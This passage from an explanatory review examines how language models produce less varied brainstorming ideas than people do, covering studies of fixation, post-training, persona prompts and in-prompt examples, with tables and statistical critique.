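Within a session, the model writes its ideas in order, so the probability of a list is

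$$p(y_1,\dots,y_{10}\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{10}p(y_k\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

When a model lists ideas, each one affects those that follow. Deng and colleagues argue that if the first idea is a smart device that tracks progress, later ones may repeat its combination of sensors and feedback. They compare this to the way product developers produce fewer and less novel ideas when they see existing products before brainstorming. However, earlier ideas could also increase variety, since a model can avoid repeating ideas that are in its context.

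### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine sessions

To measure the two mechanisms separately, Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people online and asked each to enter ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time. To exclude anyone who had consulted a chatbot, they kept only the 99 people who spent no more than a tenth of the task on other screens. They also ran 99 separate GPT-4o sessions with no persona, asking for one idea at a time and including the session's earlier ideas in each request.

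GPT-4o then labelled every idea by industry context, psychological need and product form, using 28 categories in total. The figures below for ten sessions or ten first ideas are averages over 100 random draws.

| Measure | Humans | GPT-4o | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in all 990 ideas | 28 | 23 | 28 |
| Category combinations in all 990 ideas | 208 | 89 | 810 |
| Combinations in 100 ideas from ten sessions | 59.2 | 39.5 | 100 |
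| Categories in ten first ideas | 14.29 | 8.71 | 28 |
| Combinations in ten first ideas | 8.99 | 5.98 | 10 |
| New categories per further idea (slope) | 1.020 | 1.023 | 3 |

GPT-4o both wrote and labelled the model ideas, which could have distorted the comparison. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the labelling, the gap in combinations was 224 to 90, slightly larger than with GPT-4o's labels.

The first idea in each session is the best evidence on knowledge partitioning, because no earlier idea can have influenced it. Ten people typically started with nine different combinations, while ten GPT-4o sessions started with six. Making the sampling more random does not close the overall gap. Raising the temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable) from 1.0 to 1.5 increased GPT-4o's total from 89 combinations to 97, and at 2.0 the output was often garbled.

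The slopes for people and models are almost identical. Deng and colleagues conclude that both show substantial fixation, because each adds new categories at only about a third of the maximum rate. But the maximum is a very demanding standard, since every idea would need a context, a need and a form that no earlier idea in the session had. If labels were chosen at random, with all equally likely, some would still repeat by chance, and the slope would be about 1.75. Real products are not spread evenly over the categories, so the slope without fixation is probably lower still.

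In the published figures, the first idea of a session covers three categories and each further idea adds about one, so a full session of ten ideas covers about $3+9\times1.02\approx12$. Ten first ideas from ten different people cover 14.3, so one person's ten ideas are narrower than ten people's, as fixation predicts. But ten first ideas from ten fresh GPT-4o sessions cover only 8.7 categories, fewer than the ten ideas from one session. Earlier ideas in the conversation seem to steer GPT-4o away from repetition more than they cause fixation.

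Terwiesch and colleagues found the same pattern in their study of products for college students. Their diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the ideas' embeddings. GPT-4o scored 0.679 when it wrote ideas in batches of 100 and 0.452 when it wrote one idea per session, the lowest score of any strategy they compared. For a model with a plain prompt, the shared starting point is the bigger problem, so opening ten new chats is a poor way to get ten different ideas.

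Deng and colleagues tested the distinction between the two mechanisms by changing the prompt. Giving each session a different ordinary persona made GPT-4o's first ideas about as varied as people's but lowered the slope, while a list-and-revise prompt raised it. Prompts can therefore change the two measures separately, but the experiments don't show which stage of training caused the convergence, because the researchers didn't vary the training.

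### Newer models

Deng and colleagues repeated the task with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem before answering.

| Measure | Humans | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category combinations in all ideas | 208 | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Categories in ten first ideas | 14.29 | 8.71 | 9.14 | 4.22 |
| New categories per further idea | 1.020 | 1.023 | 0.895 | 0.992 |

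Fresh sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol open with nearly the same kind of product every time. The first ideas from ten sessions cover 4.22 categories, when ten identical ideas would cover three. A single session covers about 12 categories by its tenth idea.

Deng and colleagues infer that the lack of partitioning is growing as models advance, perhaps because recent post-training puts more weight on reliability and following instructions. Two newer models are weak evidence for a trend, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, started slightly wider than GPT-4o but narrowed more than people did within the session. Still, both newer models produced fewer combinations overall than GPT-4o, so these results give no sign that the gap closes by itself.

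Terwiesch and colleagues are more optimistic, based on a ranking of older models. They had each newly tested model write 2,000 product ideas in 20 batches of 100, then scored a random 100 from each model. GPT-4's score comes from the 100 zero-shot ideas in their earlier experiment.

| Source of the ideas | Release | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Students | | 0.773 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
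| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.682 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.585 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |

The claim that newer models are more diverse rests on seven of the eight later models producing more varied ideas than the first GPT-4. Otherwise, the diversity ranking barely follows release dates. GPT-4o came out after GPT-4 Turbo but scored well below it, and o3-mini, one of the newest models, came last, with a disproportionate number of desk organizers among its ideas. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between release date and diversity is about 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Reasoning doesn't explain the low scores either, because DeepSeek R1 and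 o3-mini are both reasoning models and are at opposite ends of the ranking.

The ranking and the fitness experiment also measure somewhat different things. A model could start every session with the same product and still rank well in Terwiesch and colleagues' table, because the other ideas in its batch of 100 could vary widely.

### Other tasks and other people

Terwiesch and colleagues checked whether the gap between people and models appears outside their own classroom. They applied the same measure to data from three earlier studies, for a total of five datasets including their own. The table shows the average similarity within each pool, or the range where a study used several prompts. Higher numbers mean less diversity.

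| Task | Model | Human ideas | Ideas from or with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for college students | GPT-4 | 0.221 | 0.414–0.428 |
| Unmet needs in a circular economy | GPT-4 | 0.254 | 0.448–0.642 |
| Solutions to those needs | GPT-4 | 0.382 | 0.559–0.678 |
| Consequences of an imagined event | GPT-4 | 0.112 | 0.270 |
| Alternative uses for objects | GPT-3 | 0.172 | 0.190 |

Model ideas were more alike in every comparison, including on the two other diversity measures that Terwiesch and colleagues applied. The gap ranges from 0.38 standard deviations in the alternative-uses data to more than 5 in some of the circular-economy data. They suggest that the gap is widest on complex, open-ended problems. That may be right, but the smallest gap also came from the oldest model and a test with short answers, so these five datasets can't separate the explanations. All three measures rely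 on embeddings, so the gap sizes are approximate.

People who brainstorm with a chatbot also come up with similar ideas. In an experiment by Lee and Chung, participants solved everyday creative problems with or without ChatGPT, and those who used it produced more creative ideas than those who worked alone or with a web search. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed the experiment in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* and found that the ChatGPT users' ideas were also more alike. Participants who had never met invented the same toys. Each person may still have been pleased with the result, since they couldn't see the duplicates in other people's chats. Lee and Chung designed the tasks to assess individuals, not the variety of a group's ideas, so the experiment is indirect evidence about organised brainstorming.

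Meincke and colleagues measured diversity by counting each group of closely similar ideas as one concept. Deng and colleagues applied this method to their fitness product ideas, with a similarity threshold of 0.80. The number of separate concepts equaled 98.8% of the number of ideas in the human pool, 56.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47.8% for GPT-4o and 36.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Different models, the same metaphor

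People who switch to a different model may still get similar ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. Within one model, the average similarity of the answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same line, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Answers to paraphrases of the same request also shared exact phrases.

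The best-known example from Jiang and colleagues is a request for a metaphor about time. Answers from all 25 models fell mainly into a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The researchers mention shared data sources and contamination by text from other models as possible causes, but the companies that make the models don't publish enough about their training to check.

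In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to the reference point that Jiang and colleagues give for their similarity scale, which is the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The convergence is therefore real, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same request.

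The time metaphor holds up better than the general statistics. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Of the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The effective number of metaphors is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j\ln q_j\Big),$$

where $q_j$ is the share of metaphor $j$. It equals 3 when three metaphors are equally common, and for these 617 answers it was 1.86. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, so the picture of two clusters was wrong and the real concentration was greater. Time was also among the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

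They also tested whether other wordings bring out other ideas, using five alternative prompts that asked, for example, for an original metaphor without clichés or for something other than what most models would write. Over the twelve topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the classifiable answers to the plain prompt and 34–35% with the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. New wording mostly seems to redistribute answers among ideas that the plain prompt already produces, which is a large part of why different prompts return the same ones. However, the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't assign to any idea rose from 20% to around 40%, and some of those may have been new ideas.

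Neither study compares the models with people. This matters for the river, which people have used as a metaphor for time since antiquity, so the models may simply be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of them came from language models. The student ideas in Terwiesch and colleagues' study date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so they are a much safer baseline. If some of Deng and colleagues' participants used a chatbot and still passed the screening, the true gap on fitness products is probably larger than the published one.

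### What post-training changes

Some developers publish both the base model, which has had only pre-training, and its post-trained versions, so researchers can test the effect of post-training. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time. The base model's most common answer was also 7, so post-training exaggerated an existing preference, which the model probably picked up from people, who also favour 7.

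When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one answer, the post-trained models came much closer to an even spread, and some of the larger ones were more even than the base model. They did this by avoiding repeats. Truly random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, as did the base model's, but the post-trained models' sequences most often had none. GPT-4o's fitness products follow the same pattern, with near-identical openings across sessions and a fair spread within each session.

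West and Potts also compared four-line poems from the larger base model and two of its post-trained versions. In each of four contests, on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, online raters judged 15 poems in pairs. They rated a base-model poem the most original in all four contests and the most pleasant in none. Their overall preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and at −0.08 with originality. These results support the idea that training on average preferences works against originality, but the test was small, with four contests and five poems per model in each.

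*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) suggests that preferences are only part of the cause. The study used Olmo 3, an open family of small models with published versions from every stage of training. It measured how much 16 answers to the same request differed in meaning, on 15 tasks such as summaries, mathematics and stories. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

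| Training line | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | | 93% |

Both full lines lost more diversity from training on example answers than from preference training. The Think line's examples came from just two other models, which Karouzos and colleagues consider the likely reason for its steep early loss. The Instruct line learned from a broader mix and lost less at that stage, but the comparison is imperfect because the developers built it on top of the Think line's first stage. Still, the result suggests that the loss of diversity comes partly from models learning from the output of a few other models, rather than entirely from averaged human taste, which Deng and colleagues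 emphasise. If different companies' models learn from overlapping sources, that would also help explain why they agree.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis on how language models generate text, finds that post-training sharply narrows the range of likely continuations early in an answer. It measures this with the branching factor, $\exp\big(\tfrac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}H_t\big)$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the distribution over the token at position $t$ of an answer with $N$ tokens. The branching factor estimates how many continuations are plausible at a typical step, and would be 2 if every step were a choice between two equally likely tokens. The early narrowing would fit the narrow first ideas in the fitness experiment, although neither the thesis nor the Olmo study used a brainstorming task.

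Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping because it came from wrong or incoherent answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of Olmo 3's diversity loss remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. The trade-off between variety and quality was clearest in the stories. Both full lines lost 63% of their diversity in meaning, but a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time.

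## Roles and personas

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a particular person, such as a hospice nurse or a famous inventor. The instruction adds some text $z$ to the context, and the model conditions everything it writes afterwards on that text. The $k$-th idea in a session then comes from

$$p(y_k\mid x,z,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

A persona makes some of the ideas that the model could already produce more likely and others less likely, without giving it new knowledge. The persona stays in the context until the session ends, so it affects the tenth idea as well as the first. Deng and colleagues therefore treat a persona as a cue that determines which part of the model's knowledge a session samples. On this view, the effect of naming Elon Musk depends on which ideas his name makes likely, not on whether he is more creative than other people.

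People use personas in three ways. Some prompts name one highly creative identity, such as "the most creative person on the planet" in the plastic-bottle test. Others name one unlikely identity, such as the eight-year-old in the flying-car test. Both raised novelty scores, but they give every session the same $z$, so a hundred sessions still draw from a single distribution, though not the default one. The third way is to give each session a different ordinary person, so that a hundred sessions draw from a hundred distributions.

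The effect on a pool follows from a standard identity in information theory. Let $Y$ be the kind of idea that a session returns and $Z$ the persona it received. Then

$$H(Y)=I(Y;Z)+H(Y\mid Z),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the pool, $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the average entropy among answers from the same persona, and $I(Y;Z)$ measures how much the persona determines the idea. If everyone uses the same persona, $I(Y;Z)$ is zero.

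Personas can widen or narrow a pool of ideas, depending on how much their ideas overlap. Suppose a model without a persona spreads its answers evenly over four kinds of idea, which is 2 bits of entropy, and each of eight personas narrows it to two kinds. If no two personas share a kind, the pool covers sixteen kinds and has 4 bits, 3 from the differences between personas and 1 from the variety within each. If all eight produce the same two kinds, the pool has only 1 bit, less than with no persona.

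### Fitness founders and random strangers

Deng and colleagues tested this by repeating their fitness-product task on GPT-4o with two sets of 99 personas. In one condition, the model played a different creative entrepreneur from the fitness industry in each session, such as John Foley of Peloton or Chip Wilson of Lululemon. The researchers compiled this list with help from GPT-5.2. In another condition, the model played someone drawn at random from a public collection of more than 200,000 invented people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding or a software engineer unfamiliar with a particular search server. Deng and colleagues call these personas ordinary, meaning only that nobody selected them for creativity. The draw also included an award-winning ink chemist and a visionary car designer.

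| Measure | No persona | Fitness founders | Random people | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category combinations in all ideas | 89 | 164 | 208 | 208 |
| Combinations in 100 ideas from ten sessions | 39.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Categories in ten first ideas | 8.71 | 12.32 | 14.05 | 14.29 |
| Unique concepts (embedding clusters) | 47.8% | 84.5% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Distance from the average of the other ideas (0–100) | 6.9 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 11.6 |

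With personas of random people, GPT-4o matched humans on category combinations. The tie held when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the labelling instead of GPT-4o, with totals of 227 for the model and 224 for humans. The gain comes from the more varied first ideas.

On the last measure in the table, however, random personas close only about a third of the gap between GPT-4o and humans. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from style, because a single model wrote all the persona ideas, each in exactly one sentence. Calling the pool "equal to humans" is fair for the range of products it covers, but less certain for finer differences between ideas.

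Deng and colleagues predicted that the founders would do worse than the strangers. They argue that texts often mention famous entrepreneurs together, so their names lead the model to similar parts of what it has learned, while a random hospice nurse and a random cryptographer have less in common. This is plausible, but the founders may have done worse simply because they all came from the industry that the task was about, while the strangers came from anywhere. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The list of founders also has near-duplicates, including both co-founders of the cycling studio SoulCycle and three people behind the fitness app Sweat. A set of famous inventors from unrelated fields might have done as well as the strangers, so the result is weak evidence that creative personas are worse in general. It is better evidence that a set of similar personas is worse than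 a set of different ones.

### The cost within a session

Random personas also narrowed each session, lowering GPT-4o's slope from 1.023 new categories per additional idea to 0.875. A session of ten ideas therefore covers about 10.9 categories, compared with 12.2 for the plain prompt. Random personas help only people who collect ideas from many sessions.

The fitness-founder personas barely affected the slope on GPT-4o (0.985, a difference that could be chance). Deng and colleagues suggest that ordinary personas bring more concrete everyday details, which tie a session to one line of thought. If so, the personas that make sessions differ most from one another would also narrow each session the most.

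In earlier research from 2024, Zhao and colleagues found a similar drawback. Most of the roles they assigned to models raised novelty but lowered the number of ideas and the category spread. The creative persona in the plastic-bottle test also shortened lists. The child persona in the flying-car test widened the category spread, but only in a single answer.

These experiments don't show that the same persona makes ideas both more novel and more varied across sessions. Zhao and colleagues scored individual answers. Deng and colleagues measured the variety of pools of ideas but didn't rate novelty, and they list how their two mechanisms relate to novelty as an open question.

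### Newer models

Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same personas.

| Model and persona | Combinations in all ideas | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per further idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, none | 63 | 9.14 | 0.895 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, fitness founders | 196 | 14.11 | 0.641 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, random people | 215 | 14.11 | 0.680 |
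| GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 68 | 4.22 | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fitness founders | 172 | 12.99 | 0.815 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, random people | 198 | 13.05 | 0.816 |

Random people still produced the most combinations, but their lead over the founders shrank from 44 on GPT-4o to 26 on GPT-5.6 Sol and 19 on Gemini. The gap on GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly missed statistical significance ($p=0.07$). On both newer models, the two kinds of persona were practically tied on first ideas. The founders were slightly ahead on the average number of labels by which two ideas differ. Deng and colleagues suggest that newer models follow instructions more closely and so stay nearer to a named founder's own specialty, but they describe this as speculation.

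Using some kind of persona matters more on the newer models, mainly because their ideas are so uniform without one. Personas of random people multiplied the number of combinations by 2.3 on GPT-4o, 2.9 on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On GPT-5.6 Sol, personas triple the number of categories that ten first ideas cover.

Personas also narrow each session more than they used to. On Gemini, a session of ten ideas covers about nine categories with a random persona and eleven without. Personas are a weaker substitute for people in small pools than in large ones. Pools of 100 ideas from ten random-persona sessions contain 51.0 combinations on Gemini and 53.3 on GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 59.2 for ten people. With all 99 sessions, Gemini passes the human total and GPT-5.6 Sol comes within ten combinations of it. Pool size probably matters because the narrowness of each session has more effect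 when there are few sessions, while a large pool benefits from the number of different starting points.

### How different the personas need to be

Terwiesch and colleagues also tested personas in their study of products for college students. Their ordinary prompt gives every session the same role, beginning "You are a creative entrepreneur looking to generate new product ideas." For the persona test, they replaced the entrepreneur with a different student in each of 20 sessions, such as a nursing student who works night shifts or an aerospace student in a rocketry club. Each session produced 100 ideas, and the researchers compared a random 100 from the combined 2,000.

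GPT-4o's diversity score rose from 0.679 with the entrepreneur persona to 0.757 with student personas, close to the 0.773 for ideas by real students. No other strategy in that comparison scored higher. Putting a different Shakespeare sonnet in front of the prompt in each session raised the score only to 0.686, so varying the context isn't enough by itself. Unlike a sonnet, a persona has needs relevant to the task, such as a night worker's need to sleep during the day.

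Terwiesch and colleagues then varied how unusual the personas were. The table shows how much higher the average cosine similarity was among the generated ideas than among the real students' ideas, so smaller numbers mean more variety.

| Set of personas | Examples | Extra similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | First-year business undergraduates | 0.088 |
| Wealthy professionals | Venture capitalist, hedge fund managers | 0.048 |
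| Varied students | Pre-med student, jazz musician, veteran in a wheelchair | 0.029 |
| Unusual real people | Falconer, competitive yo-yo champion | 0.037 |
| Outlandish characters | Mars colonist, time traveller, sentient cloud | 0.055 |

The nearly identical undergraduate personas gave ideas little more varied than those of a single entrepreneur persona, whose ideas were more similar to each other than the real students' by about 0.09. The entropy identity predicts this, since personas that resemble each other add little to $I(Y;Z)$. The difference between the varied students and the unusual people could be chance ($p=0.09$). It is also no larger than the discrepancy between two published scores for the varied students, which put their gap in similarity from the real students at 0.016 in the main results and 0.029 in this comparison.

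Outlandish characters moved ideas further from those of real students, but the new ideas clustered together. GPT-4o apparently came up with similar products for a time traveller and a sentient cloud, even though the characters are very different. This is also a reason to be careful with a single unlikely persona like the eight-year-old. It may well lead to ideas that few people would have, which novelty ratings reward, but many users of the same prompt could get the same strange ideas.

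Based on their results, Deng and colleagues recommend judging a set of personas by how much its first ideas vary. How realistic or detailed each persona is matters much less. For a fitness brand, they suggest a mother returning to exercise after giving birth, a physical therapist, a rural user without a gym nearby and a competitive powerlifter. They haven't tested such hand-written sets, though the suggestion fits the results for varied students, who differed from each other but all belonged to the product's market.

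### Personas that made ideas more alike

*The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2023) reports contrary evidence. It compared GPT-4 with the entrants in an online contest for business ideas in the circular economy, which tries to reuse materials instead of discarding them. The contest received 125 eligible entries, each describing a problem and a solution. GPT-4 answered the same brief with no persona, with the profile of a contest entrant, or as an expert from one of 23 industries. It worked either in separate sessions or in one session that asked for a different solution each time.

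Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed these answers and listed the conditions as no special prompt, random persona and expert persona. By elimination, the "random" personas must be the entrants' profiles. The table gives the average similarity of the 30 answers in each condition. For the human entries, average similarity was 0.254 on problems and 0.382 on solutions.

| Part of the answer | Search | No persona | Entrant's profile | Industry expert |
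|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | One session | 0.465 | 0.560 | 0.448 |
| Problem | Separate sessions | 0.582 | 0.642 | 0.568 |
| Solution | One session | 0.562 | 0.620 | 0.559 |
| Solution | Separate sessions | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.618 |

The entrants' profiles made ideas more alike in all four rows, by 0.06 to 0.10. The experts made them slightly less alike in three rows and slightly more alike in the fourth, but with 30 answers per condition, these differences are too small to distinguish from no effect. The rows aren't fully independent, because the problems and solutions come from the same answers, but the profiles' effect is consistent enough to need an explanation.

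The measure can't be the reason, since Terwiesch and colleagues used the same one when they found that student personas helped. The most likely cause is the content of the profiles. Each contained a job title, a location, an industry and the maturity of the entrant's solution (for example, an early idea or a product on the market). The entrants had chosen their industries from a list of 23, and if many chose the same few, their profiles would have led GPT-4 to the same few topics. The expert personas were designed to cover the industries.

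The sample answers that Boussioux and colleagues published fit this account. Of the four that came from entrants' profiles, two are about food and packaging waste in Africa, and two propose online marketplaces where construction, car and industrial equipment firms can pass on surplus materials. The four from expert personas cover freight, concrete, drinks containers and mining waste. Eight answers are anecdotal evidence, and each matching pair may come from the same entrant, because the researchers appear to have used every profile in both kinds of search. Even then, the pairs would show that a profile can fix the topic so firmly that two different sessions produce almost the same proposal.

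The invented personas in Deng and colleagues' experiment had no such direct link to the task. Being a lifelong fan of a particular singer doesn't determine which fitness product to propose, so the model has to connect the two, and it does so differently for different personas. An entrant's profile, by contrast, names an industry and a region, and the easiest response is to write about the best-known waste problem there.

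Other differences between the studies may also have contributed. Every session used the same long contest brief, which included the judging criteria, so a short profile would have had less influence there than in a one-sentence request for a fitness product. GPT-4 in 2023 may also have followed personas less closely than later models do. The baselines differed too. Terwiesch and colleagues replaced a single entrepreneur persona with 20 varied student personas. Boussioux and colleagues started from no persona, so theirs could narrow GPT-4's answers without adding enough variety between sessions to compensate. The difference in baselines can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues also started from no persona and saw large gains.

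Personas didn't give GPT-4 an advantage over humans in novelty either. Two thirds of the 180 GPT-4 solutions that people rated came from prompts with a profile or an expert persona. In the published version of the study, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024) report that the human solutions were more novel on average and more often received the highest novelty ratings.

The people who entered the contest described very different problems, but GPT-4 wrote much more uniform ones when given short profiles from the same group. Job title, location and industry evidently capture little of the knowledge and experience that made the people's entries differ.

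## Examples placed in the prompt

A persona influences ideas indirectly, since the model has to get from, say, a nurse on night shifts to a product, whereas an example idea is already an answer to the request. Like a persona, the example is part of the context, so the model draws its ideas from $p(y\mid x,e)$ instead of $p(y\mid x)$, where $e$ is the example. The example shows what form an answer should take and how good it should be, but it also makes similar ideas more likely, which is rarely what someone looking for new ideas wants.

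### How the example comes back

*A Framework for Collaborating a Large Language Model Tool in Brainstorming* (Chang and Li, 2024) prints several of ChatGPT 3.5's full answers from the flying-car test. With the template alone, the model sorted short entries under headings. With the example added, it returned a flat list of 16 ideas, each roughly twice as long as the earlier entries. This change of format may be why depth rose and quantity fell.

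The answers also reused the content of the example. The prompt gave "using magnetic power to make the car hover in the air" as an example and asked for other solutions. The fifth idea in the answer was magnetic levitation, with magnetic fields lifting the car off the ground. When the prompt combined the example with the child persona, the fourth idea was a set of magnetic tracks for a car that hovers on powerful magnets.

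Chang and Li gave no credit for originality to ideas drawn from the prompt's example, because ChatGPT was only expanding on the prompt. The user also gains nothing from an idea they typed in, so the list of 16 contains only 15 suggestions. The problem is larger when many users' ideas are pooled. If a hundred people use the prompt and every answer returns the example, the pool contains a hundred copies of one idea.

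One explanation is that the model treats the example as evidence about the kind of list the user wants:

$$p(y\mid x,e)=\sum_\theta p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x,e),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over kinds of list, such as practical gadgets or playful fantasies. Suppose these two are equally likely at first, and the example is four times as likely to appear in a practical list. The probability of a practical list then rises to 80%. Six such examples would multiply the odds by $4^6=4096$ and practically rule out anything playful, while three practical and three playful examples would leave the odds even. If this explanation is right, a varied set of examples should do much less harm than a uniform one.

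A simpler explanation is that the model copies from its context. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) supports this with classification tasks in which small models saw examples with nonsense labels. Even when the nonsense labels varied, the models gave the ordinary label "dog" a probability below 0.2% and put 42% to 67% of the probability on the labels from the examples. This may not carry over well to brainstorming, because examples in a classification task look like a list of permitted answers, which a request for new ideas does not imply. The usual chat format also weakened the effect in one model tuned to follow instructions.

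### Six past successes

In May 2023, Terwiesch and colleagues tested how good examples affect GPT-4's ideas. They collected 100 ideas using the same brief they had given their students, which asked for a physical product that college students could buy for under $50. For another 100 ideas, they added "Here are some well received ideas for inspiration" and six highly rated ideas from other students who had done the same exercise. The ideas averaged 69 words without examples and 71 with them, so length explains little of any difference in ratings.

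College-age Americans rated the quality of each idea by saying how likely they would be to buy the product, on a five-step scale. The researchers converted the steps to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% and averaged about 20 ratings per idea. A separate panel rated novelty on another five-step scale, converted the same way. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the examples had no effect.

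| Measure | No examples | Six examples | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase intent | 46.4% | 49.3% | 0.057 |
| Rated novelty | 36.7% | 36.1% | 0.43 |
| Diversity | 0.585 | 0.572 | 0.036 |

The three-point gain in purchase intent narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. Terwiesch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the examples improved both the average idea and the best ideas. Of the 40 ideas with the highest purchase intent in the study, 20 came from the prompt with examples and 15 from the prompt without. By a simple test of proportions, chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. Examples may well improve the quality of ideas, but this experiment doesn't establish that they do.

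If the gain is real, it could have two causes. The six ideas in the prompt, which students had liked, could have set a standard of quality. They could also have given the model information about what students like, which would help because the raters were of student age. A third pool, generated with six mediocre student ideas in the prompt, would help separate these causes.

The 95% confidence interval for the effect on novelty runs from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.7, so any gain was small. Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that the examples may have anchored GPT-4 to familiar patterns. The diversity scores give this some support, but the novelty ratings don't, since the difference in novelty is well within chance.

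The examples made GPT-4's ideas more alike by 0.014, which is small beside the gap of about 0.19 between GPT-4 without examples and the students, but it may be an underestimate. When Claude rewrote all the ideas in one neutral style, the difference between ideas written with and without examples grew to 0.032. The student-written examples may have loosened GPT-4's writing style, which hid part of the narrowing in topics.

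Terwiesch and colleagues also checked by hand that GPT-4 had not reused or lightly edited the six examples. GPT-4 apparently didn't copy examples as ChatGPT 3.5 did, but a manual check would miss a weaker tendency to suggest similar products.

The main weakness of the design is that it used only one set of six examples and apparently drew each pool from a single chain of requests. The $p$-values treat the ideas in a pool as independent, so a second run or a different six examples could change the results more than those values suggest. Still, *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) compared 35 prompts, and those seeded with past successes also ranked near the bottom for diversity. A single example did not raise novelty in either the flying-car test or the plastic-bottle test. Examples of past successes may make ideas better, but there is no sign that they make them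 more novel or more diverse.

### What examples do to people

Psychologists call the human version of this effect design fixation. In the classic experiment, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) asked people to invent toys or creatures from another planet. Those who saw examples first tended to reuse the examples' features.

Deng and colleagues describe two causes from research on memory. Thinking of some members of a category makes the others harder to recall, and people forget where they came across an idea and mistake it for their own. Neither applies to a language model in the same way, because the example stays in its context word for word.

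Participants in an experiment by Galinsky and colleagues (2008) borrowed from examples even when told not to, perhaps because trying to avoid a thought keeps it active. Deng and colleagues suspect that models respond better to such instructions than people do, because post-training teaches them to follow instructions, but they call this speculative.

Human and machine fixation can also reinforce each other. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) reports an experiment where people saw an example avatar and then designed their own with an image generator. Some based their prompts on the brief and the example, and 206 of the 468 generated images (44%) showed humanoid robots similar to the example. Images with more of the example's features tended to be followed by sketches that also had more of them (a correlation of 0.56). The correlation doesn't prove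 that the images caused the resemblance, since a participant already fixated on the example would put its features into both the prompt and the sketch.

Examples don't always narrow people's ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a diverse set of ideas then produced more novel ones, so the choice of examples matters.

### Changing the example

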